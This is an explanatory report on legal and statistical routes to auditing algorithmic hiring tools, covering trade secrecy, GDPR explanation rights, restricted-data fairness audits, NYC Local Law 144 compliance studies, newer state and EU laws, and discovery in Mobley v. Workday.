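The 2016 Act also added whistleblower immunity to the US Code's *Economic espionage* provisions. People are not liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include it in a court filing under seal, which keeps it out of the public record. The law firm Troutman quotes the immunity's purpose as ensuring that employers "cannot bully whistleblowers or other litigants" with trade secret suits.

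The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives employees immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to government officials solely to report a suspected violation of the law. For example, an engineer at a vendor who finds that a model marks women down for career breaks could take the evidence to a state civil rights agency. The immunity also covers contractors and consultants, so it can protect an auditor whom the company has hired. An employer that leaves notice of the immunity out of its confidentiality agreements can't recover extra damages or legal fees under the Act from an employee who did not receive that notice.

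According to Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*, the Act's immunity was first used successfully in a 2018 discrimination case. A dismissed manager sued her former employer, which counterclaimed that she had disclosed trade secrets to her lawyer through a company laptop. A federal court in Pennsylvania held that the immunity covered the disclosure, which she had made under a court order.

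The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists, academics or the public. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Costa and colleagues presume that the story came from a source inside the company. If so, the source could not have relied on the immunity for giving trade secrets to a reporter. The immunity also does not excuse unlawful access to files. Because it covers liability under trade secret law, an employer may still try to sue for breach of a non-disclosure agreement.

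### The argument over secrecy

Vendors have commercial reasons to keep their scoring models secret. A model costs money to develop, and a rival with the code and weights could sell the same product without that expense. A patent might offer some protection, but the vendor would have to publish how the invention works.

Applicants could also exploit a published formula. If a résumé scorer gives points for the phrase "project management" and applicants find out, people who have never managed a project will add it. The score then becomes a worse predictor of performance and may favour people who can afford coaching. Privacy is another argument for withholding data, because the training data may contain the career histories and job ratings of thousands of people who never agreed to share them with an auditor.

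These arguments are persuasive against publishing a whole model. They are much weaker against letting an auditor examine it in confidence, and they hardly apply to selection rates, which applicants can't use to raise their scores. The strength of the gaming argument also depends on which feature is disclosed. A nursing licence is harder to fake than a phrase on a résumé, and applicants who learn that a tool looks for a licence can earn one. The privacy interest belongs to the people in the data, not to the vendor, and is a reason to remove names and restrict access.

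Much of the scholarly criticism began with criminal justice. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the law professor Rebecca Wexler argued that developers should not be able to use trade secrecy to withhold evidence from criminal defendants. A defendant is rarely a business competitor, and a court can forbid the defence team to pass the secret on. She also warned that a special privilege for trade secrets would encourage companies to claim secrecy for too much. The same reasoning applies to rejected applicants, who are also rarely competitors. But the case for disclosure is stronger in criminal cases than in ordinary civil disputes, because a defendant's liberty is at stake.

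Other legal scholars have looked for ways to hold companies accountable without making them publish their code. Sonia Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points to whistleblowers as one answer to the conflict between trade secrecy and civil rights. Ifeoma Ajunwa's *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* (2021) calls for compulsory audits and record-keeping, with outside certification of hiring tools. Costa and colleagues describe trade secrecy as a shield against accountability and call for a law requiring employers to publish transparency reports.

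Pauline Kim proposed a different remedy in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017). Under her proposal, an employer whose data-driven model disadvantages a protected group would have to show that the model is statistically valid and that flaws in its data or construction are not causing the disadvantage. An employer that kept the model secret would give up the evidence it needed for its defence, so employers would have a strong reason to demand information from vendors before buying. The Office of Legal Counsel's presumption that selection procedures are job-related would have the opposite effect.

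### Secret scores in court

American courts can order a vendor to disclose trade secrets in a civil case. Under the federal rules of procedure, a judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees a secret and what they may do with it. For example, the order might let the applicants' lawyers and their expert inspect the code but forbid them to copy or discuss it. It is therefore hard for a vendor to justify a claim that it can never show anyone its model.

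A protective order is of limited use to an auditor because it requires a lawsuit that has reached the exchange of evidence, and an expert who signs one normally can't publish what it covers. Academics and journalists outside the case may learn only what appears in the court's public rulings.

Seeing the code may not be enough either, as a dispute over teachers' jobs in Houston showed. Between 2011 and 2015 the city's school district rated teachers partly with a formula owned by the software company SAS. The formula compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the state average. The software then divided the result by its standard error and assigned it to one of five bands. Scores of −1.99 and −2.01 fell in different bands, "below" and "well below" average growth. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

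SAS refused to show its code to the teachers or even to the district, which did not check the scores itself. When the teachers' union sued, its expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores. The district also admitted that correcting one teacher's data would require rerunning the analysis for everyone, which could change other teachers' scores. A teacher therefore couldn't verify a score without data on all the other teachers.

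The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the union's main claim proceed in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (May 2017). Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith relied on a case in which the government had dismissed air traffic controllers over drug tests after a laboratory destroyed their urine samples. He reasoned that the teachers, like the controllers, had a constitutional right to test the evidence for themselves. Smith did not order SAS to publish its formula. If a public employer's use of a secret algorithm denies workers a fair process, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

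The district settled and, according to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores while the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. It also paid $237,000 in legal fees and expenses.

*Houston Federation of Teachers* is of limited help to job applicants. The constitutional guarantee of due process binds only public employers. It protected the teachers because their contracts gave them a legal interest in keeping their jobs, which someone applying for a job normally lacks. The court rejected the union's three other claims, including one that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers. The case also concerned whether the scores were correct, not whether they discriminated.

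Under Title VII, a private employer could lose a discrimination case because its vendor withholds evidence. If an applicant shows a disparate impact and the vendor will not release its validation study, the employer may be unable to prove business necessity. Employers can reduce that risk by writing a right to the evidence into the licence.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law defines a trade secret in much the same way but gives individuals a way to challenge secrecy without suing for discrimination. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, relied on trade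 secrecy to avoid explaining it further. The information it did give her suggested that her credit was very good.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person subject to an automated decision was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it, and neither would a detailed description of every step. Telling the person how much different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

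A company that considers part of the explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's and decides how much to disclose. An Austrian law normally refused access when it would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the decision also binds other national courts that face the same issue.

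An Austrian court soon applied the ruling in another credit case. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that in May 2025 the court rejected an agency's claim of trade secrecy because the agency had neither identified the secrets nor submitted them for weighing. The court gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation. It also treated the score as an automated decision because other companies relied heavily on it. The same approach could cover a vendor's hiring score that employers follow almost automatically.

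The GDPR's introductory text gives online recruiting "without any human intervention" as an example of a decision that can trigger these rights. If a recruiter at the client company makes a real choice between candidates, the vendor could argue that the rights don't apply. Courts are also still deciding what applicants can demand. In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held that general economic statistics used in a credit score are not the individual's personal data, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. The court left open whether a company must disclose those statistics as part of an explanation.

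The right to an explanation is a weak auditing tool on its own because it covers one person at a time. A woman might learn that a tool would have advanced her if she had had five years of unbroken experience, but not how many male and female applicants lack it. She would need the other applicants' data, which the company may have to show to an authority or court but not necessarily to her. An auditor could ask many applicants to request explanations and then combine the answers, although the volunteers may not be representative of everyone who applied.

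### Releasing part of the data

A company that will not hand over its full records can release summary tables, figures with random noise added, or artificial records, or it can let auditors use the real data in a secure room. All of these can protect both privacy and commercial secrets, but some preserve evidence of discrimination much better than others.

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio using only a summary table of how many people in each group applied and advanced. Such tables can also carry legal weight. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined a childcare-benefit fraud algorithm using only summary tables, and the tables later served as evidence of indirect discrimination. But an auditor who has only the totals can't look for causes or compare people with similar qualifications.

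Small groups can make even a table revealing. If one Black woman over 60 applied, her row discloses her result. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to every count. A setting called ε (epsilon) controls the amount. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise. For simple counts, the noise has a standard deviation of

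√2 / ε

which is about 3 people when ε is 0.5 and 28 when ε is 0.05. In the earlier example, 120 of 400 men and 66 of 300 women advanced. The next table shows the effect of adding noise to the two counts of people who advanced, if the group totals stay exact.

| Applicants | ε | Typical noise in each count | True impact ratio | Typical error in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.5 | 3 people | 0.73 | 0.04 |
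| 700 | 0.05 | 28 people | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 70,000 | 0.05 | 28 people | 0.90 | 0.004 |

With 700 applicants, the lighter noise matters much less than chance variation in who applied, which alone gave a range of 0.57 to 0.95. The heavier noise makes the small audit useless but barely affects the large one.

### The *Access Denied* experiments

*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) tested how well audits work with restricted data. Using public records, the researchers trained one model to predict reoffending among 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and another to predict public health insurance coverage among 221,702 low-income New Yorkers. They then compared racial groups by the share of people the parole model flagged and by how often the insurance model correctly or wrongly predicted coverage.

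The researchers kept 30% of each dataset for the audit and repeated the process over 100 random splits. This gave them a 95% range for the racial gap as measured with complete audit data. They then degraded the data and counted how many of the new estimates fell within that range. Both models had fairly small racial gaps, so the researchers also created versions with very large ones.

| What the auditor received | Estimates within the full audit's range | Typical distortion |
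|---|---|---|
| Noisy summary tables, full sample, ε = 1 | 100% | Almost none |
| Noisy summary tables, full sample, ε = 0.05 | 63–99% | Wider spread |
| A random 30% of individual records | 64–72% | Wider spread |
| Records with 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 49–95% | Small gaps look larger, large gaps slightly smaller |
| Records with six of the model's inputs removed | Under 1% to 92% | Large gaps look smaller |
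| Synthetic records | Under 1% to 7% | Gaps shrink or disappear |

The last four rows assume that the auditor has the model's predictions or can query it. An estimate outside the range may still show the right group at a disadvantage, so it is not always seriously misleading. The measure especially penalizes small samples, because their results naturally vary more than those of the full audit.

Small samples sometimes reversed the finding. When the true gap was seven points against Black parolees, the model appeared to disadvantage white parolees in 25% of samples of 500 people and more than 10% of samples of 1,000. Sampling error alone would reverse a gap of that size less often, but the simulation also retrained the model for each split and resampled the data, which added variation.

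Synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns in real ones, did worst. Of the four programs used to generate it, PrivBayes made the models look fair whether the true gap was small or very large. The other three showed a gap but understated it. A vendor could release such data in good faith and an auditor could analyse it correctly, and the audit would still miss the discrimination. Consultants and non-profit groups have nevertheless promoted synthetic data for audits.

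Removing inputs can distort the measured gap between groups when the auditor has to run the model on the incomplete records. It doesn't change the gap if the company first runs the model on complete records and includes the resulting scores. An auditor should therefore ask for those scores and find out which inputs are missing.

Zaccour and colleagues also tested audits in which the company provides neither predictions nor access to the model. The auditor then has to train a replica of the model. This worked only when the auditor had more data and accurate information about the model's type and settings. In the parole case, the auditor needed about 160% more records for at least 90% of the estimates to fall within the full audit's range.

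They recommend that organizations publish noise-protected summary tables by default, along with the sample size and the value of ε. For deeper audits, they want access to real individual records with the model's outputs, and documentation of how the records were anonymized, if they were. They advise against replacing real records with synthetic ones in any fairness audit. Companies can share fewer records or inputs if the sample stays large and the important inputs remain.

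Neither dataset concerns hiring, and the tests covered only yes-or-no predictions and two racial groups. The results for summary tables should apply well to selection rates, which are also based on simple counts. Error rates are harder to audit in hiring because employers don't learn how rejected applicants would have performed. Audits of smaller groups, such as Black women over 40, need more data and are more easily distorted by noise.

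Zaccour and colleagues did not test secure rooms or trusted intermediaries. In a secure room, which may be a physical office or a locked-down remote system, auditors analyse the real records but can take out only approved results. This avoids the distortion of synthetic data and lets auditors compare similar applicants. The company can still limit what they learn by restricting their questions or blocking results, though giving control of the room to a regulator or university would reduce this problem. Other researchers also can't easily repeat the work.

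None of these methods guarantees that the company supplied the right records. Zaccour and colleagues warn that an organization could manipulate its data before sharing it to make a biased model look fair. An auditor can ask to draw the sample independently and check its totals against the employer's count of applications. If the company chose the records and nobody checked them, the audit's statistics describe only those records.

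## Audits and disclosures that the law requires

Companies usually choose what to release about their hiring tools, but New York City has required some of them to publish audit results since July 2023. Its Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using certain tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for disparate impact within the past year and the public can read a summary. The law was the first to require such audits of commercial software, so most of the evidence on compulsory audits comes from it. Later laws elsewhere rely more on notices to applicants.

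### What Local Law 144 requires

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets two conditions that a tool must meet for the law to apply. First, the tool must produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output using a model whose inputs and weights a computer helped to choose. A keyword filter that a recruiter set up by hand does not count. Second, the employer must rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. In hiring, the rule protects only people who have applied for a specific job, so it does not cover job adverts or recruiters' searches of résumé databases.

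The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The rule does not require auditors to be licensed or accredited. The company being audited usually pays for the audit, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to please it.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of these, such as Black women. For a tool that scores people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The employer must post the counts, rates and ratios, the source of the data, the date of the audit, the date it started using the tool, and the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown. If a group makes up less than 2% of the data,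 the auditor may omit its ratio but must still include its count and rate.

Employers don't have to publish applicant records, the model or any evidence that its scores predict job performance. Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an audit "shall include but not be limited to" testing by race and sex. Auditors may therefore also test for age or disability discrimination, but few do.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark either. In one of the Department's examples of a complete audit, a tool that rates "culture fit" places 75% of Hispanic men above the median but only 25% of Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. An employer could post those results and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

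Comparing how many men and women score above the median can also understate the gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the average for women is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. With equal numbers of each, about 54% of men and 46% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, about 11.7% of men and 8.2% of women get interviews, and the ratio falls to 0.70. To judge the gap in interviews, a reader needs to know the employer's cut-off, which the law does not require the employer to post.

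### Pooled data

An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its data or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum contribution, and the posted table does not have to show the employer's own results.

In this invented example, both employers fall below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, but the pooled figure does not:

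| Data | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 240 of 400 (60%) | 270 of 600 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Employer B | 120 of 600 (20%) | 60 of 400 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 330 of 1,000 (33%) | 0.92 |

The gap nearly disappears because most of the women applied to employer A, which advances a much larger share of its applicants. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Pooling different jobs at a single employer can have the same effect.

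Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024. They often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses. This may be legal, but a job applicant reading JetBlue's table could be looking largely at data on other companies' applicants.

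If an employer has too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. About 16% of the audit reports used test data. In one case, the auditor generated fake applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results don't show how the tool scores real applicants.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Applicants often decline to give their race or sex, and the required calculations leave these applicants out. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. They also found that in several audits, the people left out far outnumbered those included.

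A reader can calculate how much the missing people might matter. Suppose n people in a group applied and s of them advanced, and another x applicants are of unknown race. If all x belonged to the group, its true selection rate would lie between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

depending on how many of them advanced. In one of the Department's sample tables, 170 of 390 Black applicants advanced (44%), compared with 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), for an impact ratio of 0.84. A note adds that the tool assessed another 250 people of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

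Gerchick and colleagues, who also use that assumption, acknowledge that it is extreme. A milder assumption is that the unknown applicants have the same racial mix as the rest, which would make about 38 of them Black. If none of those 38 advanced, the ratio would be 0.77, still below the threshold. Across the audits that disclosed the missing numbers, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on the extreme assumption and 28% on the milder one. Both percentages are worst cases, not estimates. An auditor could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants advanced, but the law does not require this.

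### Tools that employers leave out

The employer decides whether its tool meets the law's definition, and the answer can depend more on how the employer uses the tool than on the software itself. Suppose two employers use the same résumé score to choose whom to interview. One needs an audit because it gives the score 60% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 40%, while the other reverses the weights and does not need one. The law firm Fisher Phillips says that employers can properly treat themselves as not covered by the law as long as human managers play the predominant role.

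Outsiders can't check the weights, so they can't tell whether an employer that has posted nothing is breaking the law. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) is named after this problem. An employer with no posted audit may have no hiring tool, a tool it considers exempt, or an audit it has kept private.

### How many audits employers have posted

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a jobseeker might. Between late October and early November 2023, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers had chosen the employers at random from a list consisting mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. They checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

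Only 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Among the 267 advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent by email. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample leans towards professional jobs, and compliance may differ in retail or warehouse work.

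Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year for a tool in use. Some companies posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier figures, so researchers should save a copy of every audit when they find it.

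The two studies seem to disagree because they count different things. Wright and colleagues counted impact ratios and found that only nine of 386 were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues counted audits, each of which contains many ratios, and found that 53% had at least one below 0.8. Wright and colleagues' 13 distinct reports had about 30 ratios each. If low ratios were scattered at random at the rate they found, about half of such reports would contain at least one. Some of those low ratios would come from very small groups. In the Department's sample table, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, an impact ratio of 0.79. If one more advanced, the ratio would be 0.90.

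Employers probably also withhold bad results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the Cornell search began, one employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a year of one violation, while a published disparity could help applicants bring a much more expensive lawsuit. The posted audits are therefore probably a favourable sample, and nobody can use them to estimate how often hiring tools in New York have a disparate impact.

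### The state Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to its 311 hotline never reached the Department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

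The Department had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These figures are weak evidence of overall compliance because both checks covered only employers with published audits, taken from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made.

Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits, describe the city's response in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance.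 Applicants can rarely tell whether the law covers a tool, so a system that relies on their complaints will miss most violations.

The Comptroller says the law allows the Department to look for violations on its own initiative, while Wright and colleagues say it gives the Department no power to investigate proactively. If the Department does have this power, it might use it more readily now. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, who became commissioner early in 2026, has made enforcement more aggressive, with more money and staff. But that describes the Department's work as a whole, mostly on consumer protection and workers' rights, so it is only indirect evidence about Local Law 144.

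### An audit by invitation

Local Law 144 does not specify what access an auditor should have. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules leave both access and the choice of evidence largely to the auditor. A vendor that wants a deeper audit can offer much more access.

The best-known published example is *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), an audit of the vendor pymetrics. Its lead author, Christo Wilson, and his co-author Alan Mislove had also brought the *Sandvig* case. Applicants to a pymetrics client played short computer games, and a model compared their results with those of the client's successful employees. The company said it tested every model against the four-fifths rule before release.

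The auditors from Northeastern University had access to source code, documentation and data. They checked whether the code ran the fairness test as pymetrics described, whether the models used race or sex directly, and whether an employee could bypass the test by mistake or on purpose. They also examined the company's safeguards and the assumptions behind its method. They concluded that the tool did what the company claimed. Auditors with only black-box access could have checked very little of this.

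Pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of the company's staff, including its chief executive Frida Polli, co-authored the paper. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022), by Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft, treats the Pymetrics paper as a key example of a conflict of interest. Joint authorship is harder to defend than payment, because somebody has to fund an audit but the company under review does not need to help write the findings.

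The audit was also limited to the company's fairness claims. It did not test whether the game scores predicted job performance or whether the games disadvantaged disabled applicants. A model that satisfies the four-fifths rule on the vendor's test data can still fail it among a particular employer's applicants. Within those limits, the audit is stronger evidence than a Local Law 144 table, because the auditors reported how they checked the software and what they did not test.

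### From audits to notices

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required employers to assess high-risk tools every year for algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. In April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, and on 14 May the governor signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The new law is mainly about notice, whereas the old one required steps against discrimination (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

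The Colorado law covers any tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. Both employers in the earlier example would therefore have to comply, however they weighted the score. But the law excludes advertising and search, so it probably doesn't cover the delivery of job adverts and may not cover some searches for candidates.

An employer must tell applicants that it uses such a tool. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain the tool's role. By the same deadline, it must explain how to request the tool's name, version and developer, and the kinds of personal data the tool used. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask a person to reconsider the decision, where that is "commercially reasonable". The employer may withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant that it is doing so.

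The law does not require employers to calculate or publish selection rates. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice duties, and the legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, which covers less than half of one employee's time. Still, the notices could help outside auditors. A team could recruit a few hundred rejected applicants and ask them to request the details and share the replies. The team would learn which employers use which version of which tool, information that is often missing from New York's posted audits. It could then choose where to send matched applications.

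Illinois HB 3773, in force since January 2026, amended the state's existing civil rights law to make it a violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment, hiring or promotion. Employers must also give notice when they use AI for these purposes. The law does not require an audit and gives researchers little direct help. It is useful mainly because it gives applicants a state claim based on discriminatory effects, while federal agencies have stopped bringing disparate-impact cases.

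California's civil rights regulations, which took effect in October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring. They make evidence of anti-bias testing relevant when an employer defends itself, which gives employers a reason to commission an audit even though the regulations do not require one. Employers must also keep data from hiring tools for four years. Applicants who sue can ask for these records, but outsiders have no right to see them.

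The EU's AI Act covers more of the hiring process than the American laws, because its high-risk category includes software that targets job adverts as well as software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. Vendors will have to examine their training data for bias, document how the system works and register it in a public database. They will assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027.

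| Law | What an applicant can learn | What a regulator can obtain | What an outside researcher can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | That the employer uses a covered tool, and what it assesses | Evidence from investigations; employers need not submit their audits | Posted counts, rates and impact ratios, if the employer considers its tool covered |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | The tool's role in a rejection and, on request, its name, version and data sources | Compliance records, which companies must keep for three years | Any notice posted publicly, and yearly enforcement totals from 2028 |
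| Illinois, HB 3773 | That the employer uses AI | Evidence from investigating a complaint | Nothing that the statute requires employers to publish |
| California, civil rights regulations | Little without making a legal claim | Hiring-tool data from the past four years, in an investigation | Nothing that the regulations require employers to publish |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | That a high-risk tool is in use, and its role in certain decisions | Technical documents, training data and sometimes source code | A database entry with the tool's purpose and a short account of its inputs and logic |

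## Obtaining hiring records through a lawsuit

Applicants who sue can get records that no disclosure law makes public. In discovery, the stage of an American civil case in which the parties exchange evidence, plaintiffs can demand documents and data, question employees under oath and subpoena companies outside the case. Under the federal rule, as Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler summarized it in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (Northern District of California, 2025), a party may obtain anything relevant to a claim or defence if it is not privileged and the burden is proportionate to the needs of the case. A plaintiff's expert could therefore use the employer's actual applicants to calculate selection rates for the version of the tool it used.

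Before rejected applicants can obtain hiring records through a lawsuit, their complaint has to survive a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they make a violation plausible, a standard that requires more than possibility but less than probability. Applicants must usually meet it without knowing how the algorithm scored them or anyone else.

One applicant found evidence of age discrimination by applying twice. According to a 2022 lawsuit by the EEOC, the tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected her application when she gave her real date of birth, then offered her an interview when she sent the same application with a more recent one. Few application forms ask so directly for a protected trait, so most plaintiffs have to rely on weaker evidence.

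### Pleading a case against a vendor

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through the company's software, and every employer had turned him down. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. He had not identified a specific practice that caused a disparity, or a legal basis for holding a vendor responsible for its customers' hiring.

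In his second complaint, he alleged that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer and an agent of the employers. In July 2024 Lin rejected the employment-agency theory because nothing suggested that Workday recruited candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). She accepted the agency theory because Workday's customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Without that ruling, applicants would have had to sue employers one at a time, without Workday as a defendant.

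Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims go ahead. She relied on the number and timing of the rejections, and on Mobley's allegations that he was qualified for all the jobs and that Workday had trained its software on biased data. The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case* reports that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

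These facts are weak statistical evidence of discrimination. If each application had an independent 5% chance of getting past screening, 100 straight rejections would happen about 0.6% of the time. At a 2% chance, they would happen 13% of the time. Neither figure shows whether race or age played a part, and a rejection in the middle of the night suggests only that a computer sent it, perhaps because of one answer on the form. But Mobley needed only a plausible account at this stage. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion on disparate impact calls for judges to require more in the first filing, although it doesn't cover age claims.

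### From one applicant to thousands

Under the age discrimination statute, other people join a case like Mobley's by opting in, so a court first decides whether to have them notified. Lin gave preliminary approval for notice on 16 May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard a "low bar". Lin found that the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants could count as a single policy. Differences between the applicants did not yet matter because they were "alike in the central way that matters", according to Mealey's' *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). After the parties exchange evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to reconsider and break up, or "decertify", the group.

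Workday then tried to exclude applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a company it bought in 2024, arguing that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms. On 29 July 2025 Lin put off considering that argument until the decertification stage and ordered Workday to identify the customers using HiredScore's AI features.

The plaintiffs received a customer list on 7 October 2025 but did little with it for three months. In her *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin noted that their lawyers had not subpoenaed any outside company and appeared not to have opened, or even downloaded, whole volumes of documents that Workday had produced months earlier. She wrote that the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel", but accepted that some extension was probably appropriate, partly because Workday was still producing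 documents. Plaintiffs with a right to evidence still need lawyers with enough staff and money to pursue it, especially in a case about hundreds of employers.

### The order of 29 May 2026

The plaintiffs had been asking for Workday's bias tests and its customers' applicant data since at least the spring of 2025. A year later, Beeler, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ruled on those two requests and two others.

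| What the plaintiffs wanted | Ruling | What it could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Data, code and results from Workday's bias tests | Privileged | Whether Workday had found gaps between groups, and how it looked for them |
| Customers' applicant data | Not in Workday's control | Selection rates at each employer |
| Workday's own workforce reports to federal agencies | Workday must produce them | Who works at a company that hires with the same tools |
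| Applicants' names and other details removed from the data | Moot | Clues to race or sex where nobody recorded them |

The last request failed because the plaintiffs had said in their own subpoenas to other companies that they did not need names.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice. It is a much stronger barrier than trade secrecy because judges do not normally order a party to hand over privileged material, even under a protective order. Its main limit is that it covers what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court said in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). The plaintiffs argued that test data and code written by data scientists were such facts.

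According to Favro's *AI Governance*, Beeler agreed that the tests were relevant, even if they were "not the best evidence" of disparate impact. But Workday had shown that its lawyers chose the data as well as ordering the tests, that the purpose was legal advice, that it had not submitted the material to a regulator, and that it had restricted access to people who needed the material for that advice. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* traces the reasoning to *Suboh v. Bellsouth*, a 2004 ruling from Georgia. Under that ruling, raw data is not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can be, because they may reveal the lawyer's thinking.

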